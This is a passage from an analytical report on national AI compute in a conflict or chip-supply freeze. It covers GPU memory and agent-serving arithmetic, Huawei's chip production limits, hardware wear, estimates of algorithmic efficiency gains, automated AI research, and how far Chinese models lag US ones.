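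In a war, the size of Colossus 2 would also be a weakness, because destroying that one site would remove as much computing power as 14 Horingers have.

### Fitting a trillion weights onto chips

A common type of server holds eight Nvidia chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. One copy of a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, fits with 128 gigabytes to spare. If one chip fails, the other seven have only 987 gigabytes, and the model no longer fits.

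The spare memory matters because the chips have to store a record of each conversation as well as the model's weights. This record, known as the KV cache, saves them from processing all the earlier text again for each new word. Agents accumulate a lot of text as they work through long tasks. SemiAnalysis notes that such long conversations strain the chips' memory, and operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks. A server with 128 gigabytes left over would also need to do this once it had enough conversations to fill that space.

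Memory speed is a separate limit. For every token a model writes, the chips have to read the weights from memory. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT can read 4 terabytes per second and has up to 144 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them could hold the one-terabyte model and read all of it 32 times a second, so a single user would get at most 32 tokens per second if every token required all the weights. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the chips can serve many users with each reading, so the real output is much higher.

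Four of Nvidia's B300s have the same total memory and reading speed as those eight Ascends. They can do more than three times as much 4-bit arithmetic, but the two sets should perform about equally on work that depends mainly on reading memory, if the software is equally good. They would also cost about the same at Epoch's prices, one of which is a guess. The comparison slightly favors Huawei, because Epoch expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to have only 96 gigabytes each, and it would then take eleven of them to hold the model.

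### Chips for a million agents

Suppose a country wants a million AI agents working at once, each writing 35 tokens (about 26 words) per second without a break. Epoch AI's Huawei report cites SemiAnalysis measurements of a rack of 72 linked Nvidia B300-class chips running at about this speed per user. The rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

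The million agents need 35 million tokens per second in total, and dividing by the output of one chip gives the number of chips.

| Output per chip | Agents per chip | Chips needed | Racks of 72 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 tokens per second | 55 | 18,200 | 253 | 46,000 |
| 9,228 tokens per second | 264 | 3,800 | 53 | 9,500 |

The same chips would fill about 2,300 ordinary eight-chip servers in the first case and 470 in the second. The real numbers would probably be higher, because chips in separate servers exchange data more slowly than chips in one rack.

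These totals are small next to the national stocks. By this estimate, even Horinger has enough chips for nearly two million agents at the slower rate. But the number of chips needed could easily be ten times higher. Epoch does not say which model ran in the test, and a larger one would be slower. An agent's long memory of its task would slow it further. On the other hand, agents often pause while a program runs or a web page loads, which frees the chip for others. If real output were a tenth of the slower figure, a million agents would need 182,000 chips, or about 456,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than five times Horinger's capacity but less than half of Colossus 2's.

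Even with this pessimistic figure, the United States could still run nearly 7 million agents after losing 90 percent of its 31 million H100-equivalents. China, with 4.3 million H100-equivalents and an equally good model, could run more than 9 million. China would have more capacity, but the United States could still use millions of agents for research or defense. It could no longer serve everyone else at the same time.

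A country that switched from the slower serving program to the faster one would also get nearly five times as much output from the same chips, enough to make up for losing 79 percent of them. The best developers presumably use fast software already, so they have less to gain.

### Measuring capacity to run agents

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. Epoch AI therefore introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the index also accounts for a chip's memory and how fast chips can exchange data. Epoch combines the index with chip sales to estimate the world's "agentic inference capacity," or how much agent work all the chips sold so far could do.

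That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips probably explain much of the difference, because the index counts better memory and faster links as well as arithmetic. In Nvidia's recent racks, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack. A model too big for one chip runs much better when all its parts sit inside the same fast network, and counting arithmetic alone leaves out this advantage.

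If a country lost its newest clusters in an attack, its capacity to run agents would therefore probably fall by a larger percentage than its computing power measured in H100-equivalents. A freeze would also end this kind of growth, which depends on new hardware.

China's position also depends on the measure used. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with low computing power to comply with export controls but very fast memory. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet suggests that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the stock inside China would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million. China may therefore be closer to the United States in its capacity to run models than the usual figures suggest.

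However, Epoch considers Huawei's programming tools far less mature than Nvidia's, so Ascend chips probably deliver a smaller share of their theoretical performance in real use than Nvidia's do.

Another measure, agents per megawatt, may suit wartime better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents on a system, finds the most agents the system can serve at an acceptable speed, and divides that number by the power the system draws. A country that kept its chips but lost its power stations would care most about this measure.

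### What limits Huawei

If Taiwan's supply were frozen, the number of chips Huawei could add would depend mainly on its memory supply. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but many of them rely on foreign parts.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably China (a slower type than HBM) |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old foreign stockpile and smuggling |
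| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggling |

These chips total 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 155,000 to 400,000. The first figure is at least twice the second even though the year is nearly over, which suggests that Huawei's supply chain is hard to track.

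Chinese companies stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese suppliers, mainly the memory maker CXMT, and on whatever it can smuggle. Its 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 500,000 counting only the chips with Chinese memory.

The faster memory is the scarcest. Chips running a model first process the user's input, which takes mostly arithmetic, and then generate the answer, which depends mostly on memory speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage so that it could use slower memory there and save the faster memory for the 950DT.

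Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand inside China already exceeds what it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. That would take half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects in 2026.

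Manufacturing also limits Huawei. Its partner SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei made the 950's computing parts smaller than the 910C's. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 has about half the performance of an H100, which is less than the 910C has. The Council on Foreign Relations had already pointed out this apparent step backward, based on Huawei's published plans.

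Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented an accelerated version of these plans in September. Epoch still expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first to come close to the Nvidia B200 of late 2024. In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack layers of computing circuits, first in phone chips and then, in 2030, in AI chips. By 2031, it aims to match the transistor density of chips from a far more advanced factory.

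Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, or about 3 percent if chips are compared by how fast they read memory instead of how fast they do arithmetic. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

### Who loses in which freeze

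Epoch's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia assumes that Nvidia keeps growing. If TSMC stopped production, Nvidia's better designs would not matter, because nobody could make them. Huawei's output would then have to be compared with the chips the United States already had.

Different freezes would hurt the two countries in different ways.

| What stops | New chips the United States loses | Computing China loses |
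|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan | Nearly all | New Nvidia chips, bought or smuggled |
| South Korean memory exports | Most | Smuggled memory, and new Nvidia chips |
| Smuggling and renting abroad | Almost none | Smuggled chips and memory, and over a third of the computing it uses now |
| SMIC or China's memory factories | None | Huawei's chips |

A conflict over Taiwan would probably combine the first and third rows. The United States would keep the chips it had but stop adding to them. China would keep adding Huawei's chips, but on the first day foreign operators could cut off its access to the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents it rents. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production with Chinese memory, replacing that capacity would take about two years.

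A milder freeze aimed only at China may already have begun. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

Suppose Taiwan's supply stopped at the end of 2026 and the freeze lasted for years. If Huawei kept up its production of chips with slower memory and met Epoch's forecast for the rest, China would add perhaps 2.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. It would then have 6.6 million, about a fifth of the American stock. But in Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China would produce the equivalent of roughly 40 to 60 percent of the American stock of 31 million in that year alone. At the top of that range, China could come close to matching the American stock by the end of 2030, especially if many American chips had worn out by then.

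For that to happen, China's memory makers would have to expand enormously during a war or its aftermath, when foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment would probably have stopped selling to them. The United States would also have to go four years without replacing TSMC's packaging, even though new plants in Arizona and Indiana are due to open in 2028. A freeze of a year or two would barely reduce the American lead in installed compute.

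Another Epoch study finds China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, including a shock in Taiwan. The study seems to measure damage to the whole economy, because it traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. China's factories put chips into a great many products, so China could suffer more economically than the United States and still be the only one of the two adding AI chips in quantity.

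### How a stock wears out

Without replacements, a country's stock shrinks as chips fail. The published totals give little indication of how fast. ChinaTalk, for example, counts the chips China has acquired without subtracting any that have burnt out. The table below therefore uses three hypothetical failure rates to show how much the remaining stock depends on them.

| Chips that fail each year | Still working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Eight-chip servers with no failed chip after 3 years |
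|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 97% | 91% | 86% | 48% |
| 10 percent | 90% | 73% | 59% | 8% |
| 20 percent | 80% | 51% | 33% | 0.5% |

The last column is much worse than the others because a server needs all eight chips to hold the trillion-weight model. At a 10 percent annual failure rate, nearly three quarters of the chips would still work after three years, but hardly any server would have all eight working. Owners could avoid most of this loss by moving good chips from broken servers into others, or by storing the weights in 4 bits so that the model fits on four chips. A country in a freeze would need technicians and spare parts almost as much as new chips.

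A freeze would at least begin with mostly new hardware, because more than half of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2026 will have shipped during that year. Older chips can stay useful too. Colossus 1, which set the record for the largest site in September 2024, is still in service and is used by Anthropic.

Even at the 10 percent rate, wear would take more than twenty years to remove as much of the American stock as a strike that destroyed 90 percent of it.

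China's stock may wear out faster than America's. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not repair large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could. But China would have new Ascends to replace chips that fail. Adding 500,000 H100-equivalents a year would keep a stock of 4.3 million from shrinking unless more than about 12 percent of it failed each year.

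## Studies of how far better algorithms replace chips

A country that has lost many of its chips can get more from the rest by improving its algorithms. Whether this could make up for a large loss depends on how fast algorithms improve and on whether they would keep improving at that pace once the stock of chips stopped growing.

### Measuring progress in methods

The standard measure is the compute efficiency gain, which is the computing an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the computing a new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 12 units and the new one needs 4, the gain is 3. With that gain, a developer whose chips supply 10 units of computing has 30 units of effective compute. Better data count as an improvement in method, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that they account for much of the recent progress.

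Rerunning old methods at every scale would cost too much, so most estimates come from models that developers have already released. For each model, the analyst needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of the training computing, since developers often keep the actual figure secret. The analyst can then track the smallest amount of computing that any model has needed to reach a chosen score. If that minimum falls from 100 units to 25 in two years, methods have improved by a factor of 2 a year. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a statistical model that predicts capability from computing and date, and attribute to better methods any gains that computing does not explain.

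Both approaches have little data to work with. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone implies a fivefold gain every month, or 244 millionfold a year. Ho doubts that the comparison reflects any real progress in methods.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier, equivalent to about a threefold efficiency gain each year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others. It covers pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Most newer estimates of the yearly gain are higher.

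Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability a developer gains from extra computing and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta applied the same recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

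That result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20 because its k is lower. A lower k means that extra computing adds less capability, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Across the three generations, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. Tracking the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, gives about 9 times a year.

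The same data suggest roughly how much a freeze would slow progress. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3. A developer with a fixed amount of computing would therefore advance at slightly more than half its previous pace, provided its methods kept improving as before.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found much faster progress in models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 60. Scher expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. These figures describe catching up, which means reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached. They include post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model's behavior and reasoning.

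*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the inference price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. That price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, the study looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, an estimate of the gain from better algorithms, was a factor of about 3 a year.

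| Estimate | What needs less computing | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catching up with a known level | 20 | 2–200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model of a given quality | 3 | – |
| Ho's best guess at Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 |

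The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods and distill stronger models. Distillation can look like an enormous efficiency gain because analysts usually count only the new model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the larger model it was distilled from with 3 percent of the training compute, but this was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model.

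Statistical assumptions also widen the range of estimates. The 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho, its lead author, now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill of MIT suggests in a critique that true growth could be up to nine times slower. Test scores may also overstate recent models' abilities, because some developers train specifically for the tests. Ho still estimates progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times, but considers the evidence shoddy.

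*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author reports having no experience training language models, is more skeptical. It estimates that improvements in core learning methods have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, not counting the invention of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. It accepts the threefold yearly gain for inference but attributes most of it to distilling ever better large models into small ones. If so, that gain would probably slow in a freeze, because developers could keep distilling the largest existing models but would find it harder to train larger ones.

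### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates come from years in which developers kept adding chips, and the computing used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, meaning their efficiency gain grows with the amount of computing a developer uses. A developer that adopts such a method once and then keeps buying chips will appear to invent better methods every year.

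*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the historical record of algorithmic progress newer model components explain. The researchers replaced newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, along with the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold.

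They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, so even the largest was more than 30,000 times smaller than a trillion-weight model. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. According to their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. The gains from newer Transformer components and from changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, showed almost no growth with computing.

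A 2022 correction to the rules for dividing computing between model size and training data also mattered more at large scale. Developers had been putting most of any extra computing into bigger models, following advice known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, was to increase training data as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its benefit from published formulas rather than new experiments.

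In their projection for the computing budgets of 2023, the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and all the changes that help equally at every scale for 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360 (the rounded factors give slightly more). Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which puts the share of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent changes, at 88 percent of the total. The 2024 paper's figure for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data could account for part of it.

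The projection extends far beyond the experiments. According to Epoch AI, no run used more than 10^18 calculations, while the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10^22, or 13,000 times as much. Small errors in the curves grow over that range. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 calculations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so that finding is more certain than the total itself.

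Their result also shows that a rate of progress can mislead because it depends on the baseline. Many current models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Suppose a developer trains a series of these models with more computing power each year but never changes its methods. The series appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, which the researchers assume it beats by a constant factor of 2. A country in a freeze needs gains over the methods it already uses, so rates measured against old baselines could make its prospects look far too good.

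Scale-dependent methods also favor whoever has more chips. For example, if a new method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing, and it multiplies the effective compute of a country with 10 units of chips by 4, it multiplies that of a rival with 100 units by 8. If both countries adopt it, the rival's lead in effective compute grows from 10 times to 20 times.

Later work may strengthen the case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the benefit of a mixture of experts at 7 times and 20 times, and both found that it grew with scale. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models, probably depends on scale. That method reinforces successes, so it does little for a model too weak to succeed. But nobody has measured the effect cleanly, and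 at least one data technique, filtering out poor text, seems to help small training runs more than large ones.

Another objection, from Ho, is that models became much more capable in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain those gains, while scale-dependent methods cannot easily do so.

### Progress with a fixed stock of chips

Forethought used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to work out how much efficiency would have improved if the scale of training had stayed constant. With computing growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had been held at 10^18 calculations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers.

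A real example that doesn't involve that switch gives a similar rate. GPT-2, already a Transformer, cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a program called nanochat now trains an equally good model for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 comes from better data, learning methods and software, and equals 1.9 times a year over seven years. The split between these causes is a guess, and the comparison concerns a very small model.

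Both rates may be too high for a real freeze, because the researchers who found the better methods had more chips for experiments every year, even though the training runs in these comparisons stayed small. Small tests can also mislead researchers. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers might also discard a method whose benefits appear only in large runs.

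Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this dependence on experiments into a forecast. They measure capability by time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 7 months while the computing used for research and training also grew exponentially. In their model, methods improve according to

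dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the computing available for experiments. More experiments speed up discovery, but each improvement makes the next one proportionally harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth as well, and the growth of the time horizon becomes proportional to the growth of computing. Halving one halves the other.

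Setting the growth of computing to zero therefore implies zero exponential growth in the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues did not run that case, and the proportionality holds only in the long run. In the meantime, methods would still improve, but by smaller and smaller percentages. If they were improving at an exponential rate g when the freeze began, their equation gives

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

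after t years, with A starting at 1. The researchers estimate that methods had been improving about 3.5 times a year, so g is about 1.25. They also cite an estimate for OpenAI that makes λ and β nearly equal, but not one for how large each is. The table tries two values. The last column assumes that the developer also loses 90 percent of its computing for experiments, which multiplies g by 0.1^λ.

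| λ and β | Years to a tenfold gain if chips keep growing | If chips are frozen | If frozen after losing 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 72 |

The 72 years should not be taken literally, because the model assumes that computing alone limits research. An appendix adds human researchers to the model. If a company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, stopping the growth of computing would slow it by about 90 percent, and the horizon would double roughly every six years instead of every seven months.

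Whitfill and colleagues offer limited but useful evidence from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. Their fit implies that a developer using the same methods with a tenth of the compute would get a model that handles tasks about a third as long. At the historical pace, that difference equals 10 to 11 months of progress. They do not consider the test decisive, and the relationship levels off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, which would mean that a slowdown in computing sets progress back more than their main forecast suggests.

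### When software progress could sustain itself

The forecast deliberately leaves out the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Better methods would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers. Progress might then accelerate without any new chips, and a freeze would be the most direct test of whether it does.

Whether AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles too, which makes the AI research force twice as productive on the same chips. The next doubling of effort then takes as long as the last, so progress stays exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before.

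If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next takes about four months and the one after that three. If r is 0.5 instead, those two doublings take one year and two years. This simple version assumes that AI labor is the only input. Losing chips would still slow progress in this version, because a tenth of the chips would run a tenth as many AI researchers, and every doubling would take ten times as long.

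Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI, some assume that methods improve only 3 times a year, and using Ho's figure of 10 would raise r several-fold. But those estimates would be too high if the gains attributed to researchers came from scaling up a few existing methods. Ho considers a self-sustaining acceleration less likely than before, though still possible, and gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year. That is far more cautious than Redwood Research's median estimate of a millionfold gain.

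Coordination could be another limit. According to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

### Automated research in late 2026

AI already does much of the work in frontier laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set priorities and judged results. They stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

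In figures OpenAI published in November, AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. That weakness would matter in a freeze, because better inference software is one of the quickest ways to get more work out of existing chips.

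Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu's remark does not separate the effect of that help from the effect of additional chips.

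Epoch AI measured engineering output at OpenAI from the outside, using the public code of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. That is a large increase, but it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone discovers better training methods.

Research also still depends on chips. OpenAI describes computing as "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a great deal, so AI agents alone do not explain the record. Running the agents takes chips too. By August, the heaviest tenth of users were each consuming more than $7,000 of AI output a day at list prices.

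After a security scare that August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Chips were evidently scarce enough that plenty of other experiments had been waiting for them. Losing 90 percent of its chips would immediately hurt a company in that position, however many copies of its AI researchers it could make.

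### How long it takes to make up for lost chips

If a share s of a country's chips survives and its methods improve by a factor of m each year, it regains its old effective compute after

log(1/s) / log(m)

years. The table applies this to several of the rates above. Its last column slows research to a fifth of its normal speed, by the same rule of thumb as in the discussion of late attacks.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years to offset a 50 percent loss | Years to offset a 90 percent loss | 90 percent loss, research at a fifth of the speed |
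|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 8.8 | 44 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5 |

No one knows how fast algorithms would improve during a real freeze. The figure of 10 times a year comes from a period when computing was growing rapidly, so the one-year recovery is probably too optimistic. About 2 times a year looks more reasonable for a country that keeps its chips but gets no new ones. A country that has just lost 90 percent of its chips would improve more slowly than that unless it learned of other countries' discoveries, which often spread through published research and leaked know-how.

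It can be very useful for a country to regain the effective compute it has lost, even if its rival has more. In the earlier example, the United States could still run nearly 7 million AI agents after losing 90 percent of its chips. If inference became 3 times as efficient each year, it could run about 20 million agents of the same quality after one year and 60 million after two. Air defense, logistics and code repair often depend on having enough agents to do the job, regardless of how many the rival has.

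Better algorithms do not restore a country's relative standing if its rival's algorithms improve at the same rate. The same attack leaves the United States with 3.1 million H100-equivalents against China's 4.3 million. If algorithms in both countries improve 3 times a year, the United States regains its original effective compute of 31 million H100-equivalents after 2.1 years, but by then China has 43 million. The United States still has 72 percent of China's effective compute, the same share as on the day after the attack.

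Better methods change the ratio of US to Chinese effective compute only if one country has a lead in them. If the United States lost nine tenths of its chips, it would need methods about 1.4 times as efficient as China's to match China's effective compute. That would take a lead of between three and four months if efficiency triples each year, or nearly six months if it doubles. The United States has an average lead of seven months, so it might still be slightly ahead for training purposes. But some of that lead reflects China's shortage of chips rather than worse methods.

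The lead would also be hard to keep. The two countries' chip stocks would be so close in size that the United States could no longer run many more experiments than China. China would be catching up with known methods, which Scher's estimates suggest is much faster than finding new ones, and it could steal or infer some of what it lacked.

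## How Chinese developers have competed with fewer chips

Chinese developers have been trying to catch up with fewer chips since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The United States tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese developers' record since then is a partial natural experiment in competing with a restricted chip supply, because anyone can compare their models with the leading country's.

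The export controls are an imperfect test of how well developers can compete with fewer chips. Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips even without the controls, because they have less money to spend. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies also get around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting others abroad. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports a senior American official's statement that DeepSeek had probably trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. In January 2026 Washington also began to consider sales of Nvidia's older H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse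 them.

### The gap between the models

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, as measured by Epoch AI's combined capability score. Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. Chinese developers have sometimes followed more quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months later.

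Estimates for 2026 vary a lot with the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, which are harder for developers to train for.

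| CAISI test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests (average of three) | 96% | 98% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 perform almost equally well in mathematics, but CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving.

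Claims of near parity deserve some suspicion, especially when they come as percentages. The difference between two scores shrinks as both models approach the top of a test, even if one of them would do much better on harder work. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

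The closest China has recently come to the US frontier was probably in July, when the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader measure. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent in British and American government tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

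These lags measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current one. A forward-looking lag estimates how long the follower will need to match the leader's current model. scaling01 expected the two fastest-improving Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, after about 8.6 and 8.8 months. That forecast is less certain because it assumes that recent trends continue, but it is closer to what a government would want to know in a race. Both kinds of lag leave out models that American companies have finished but not released.

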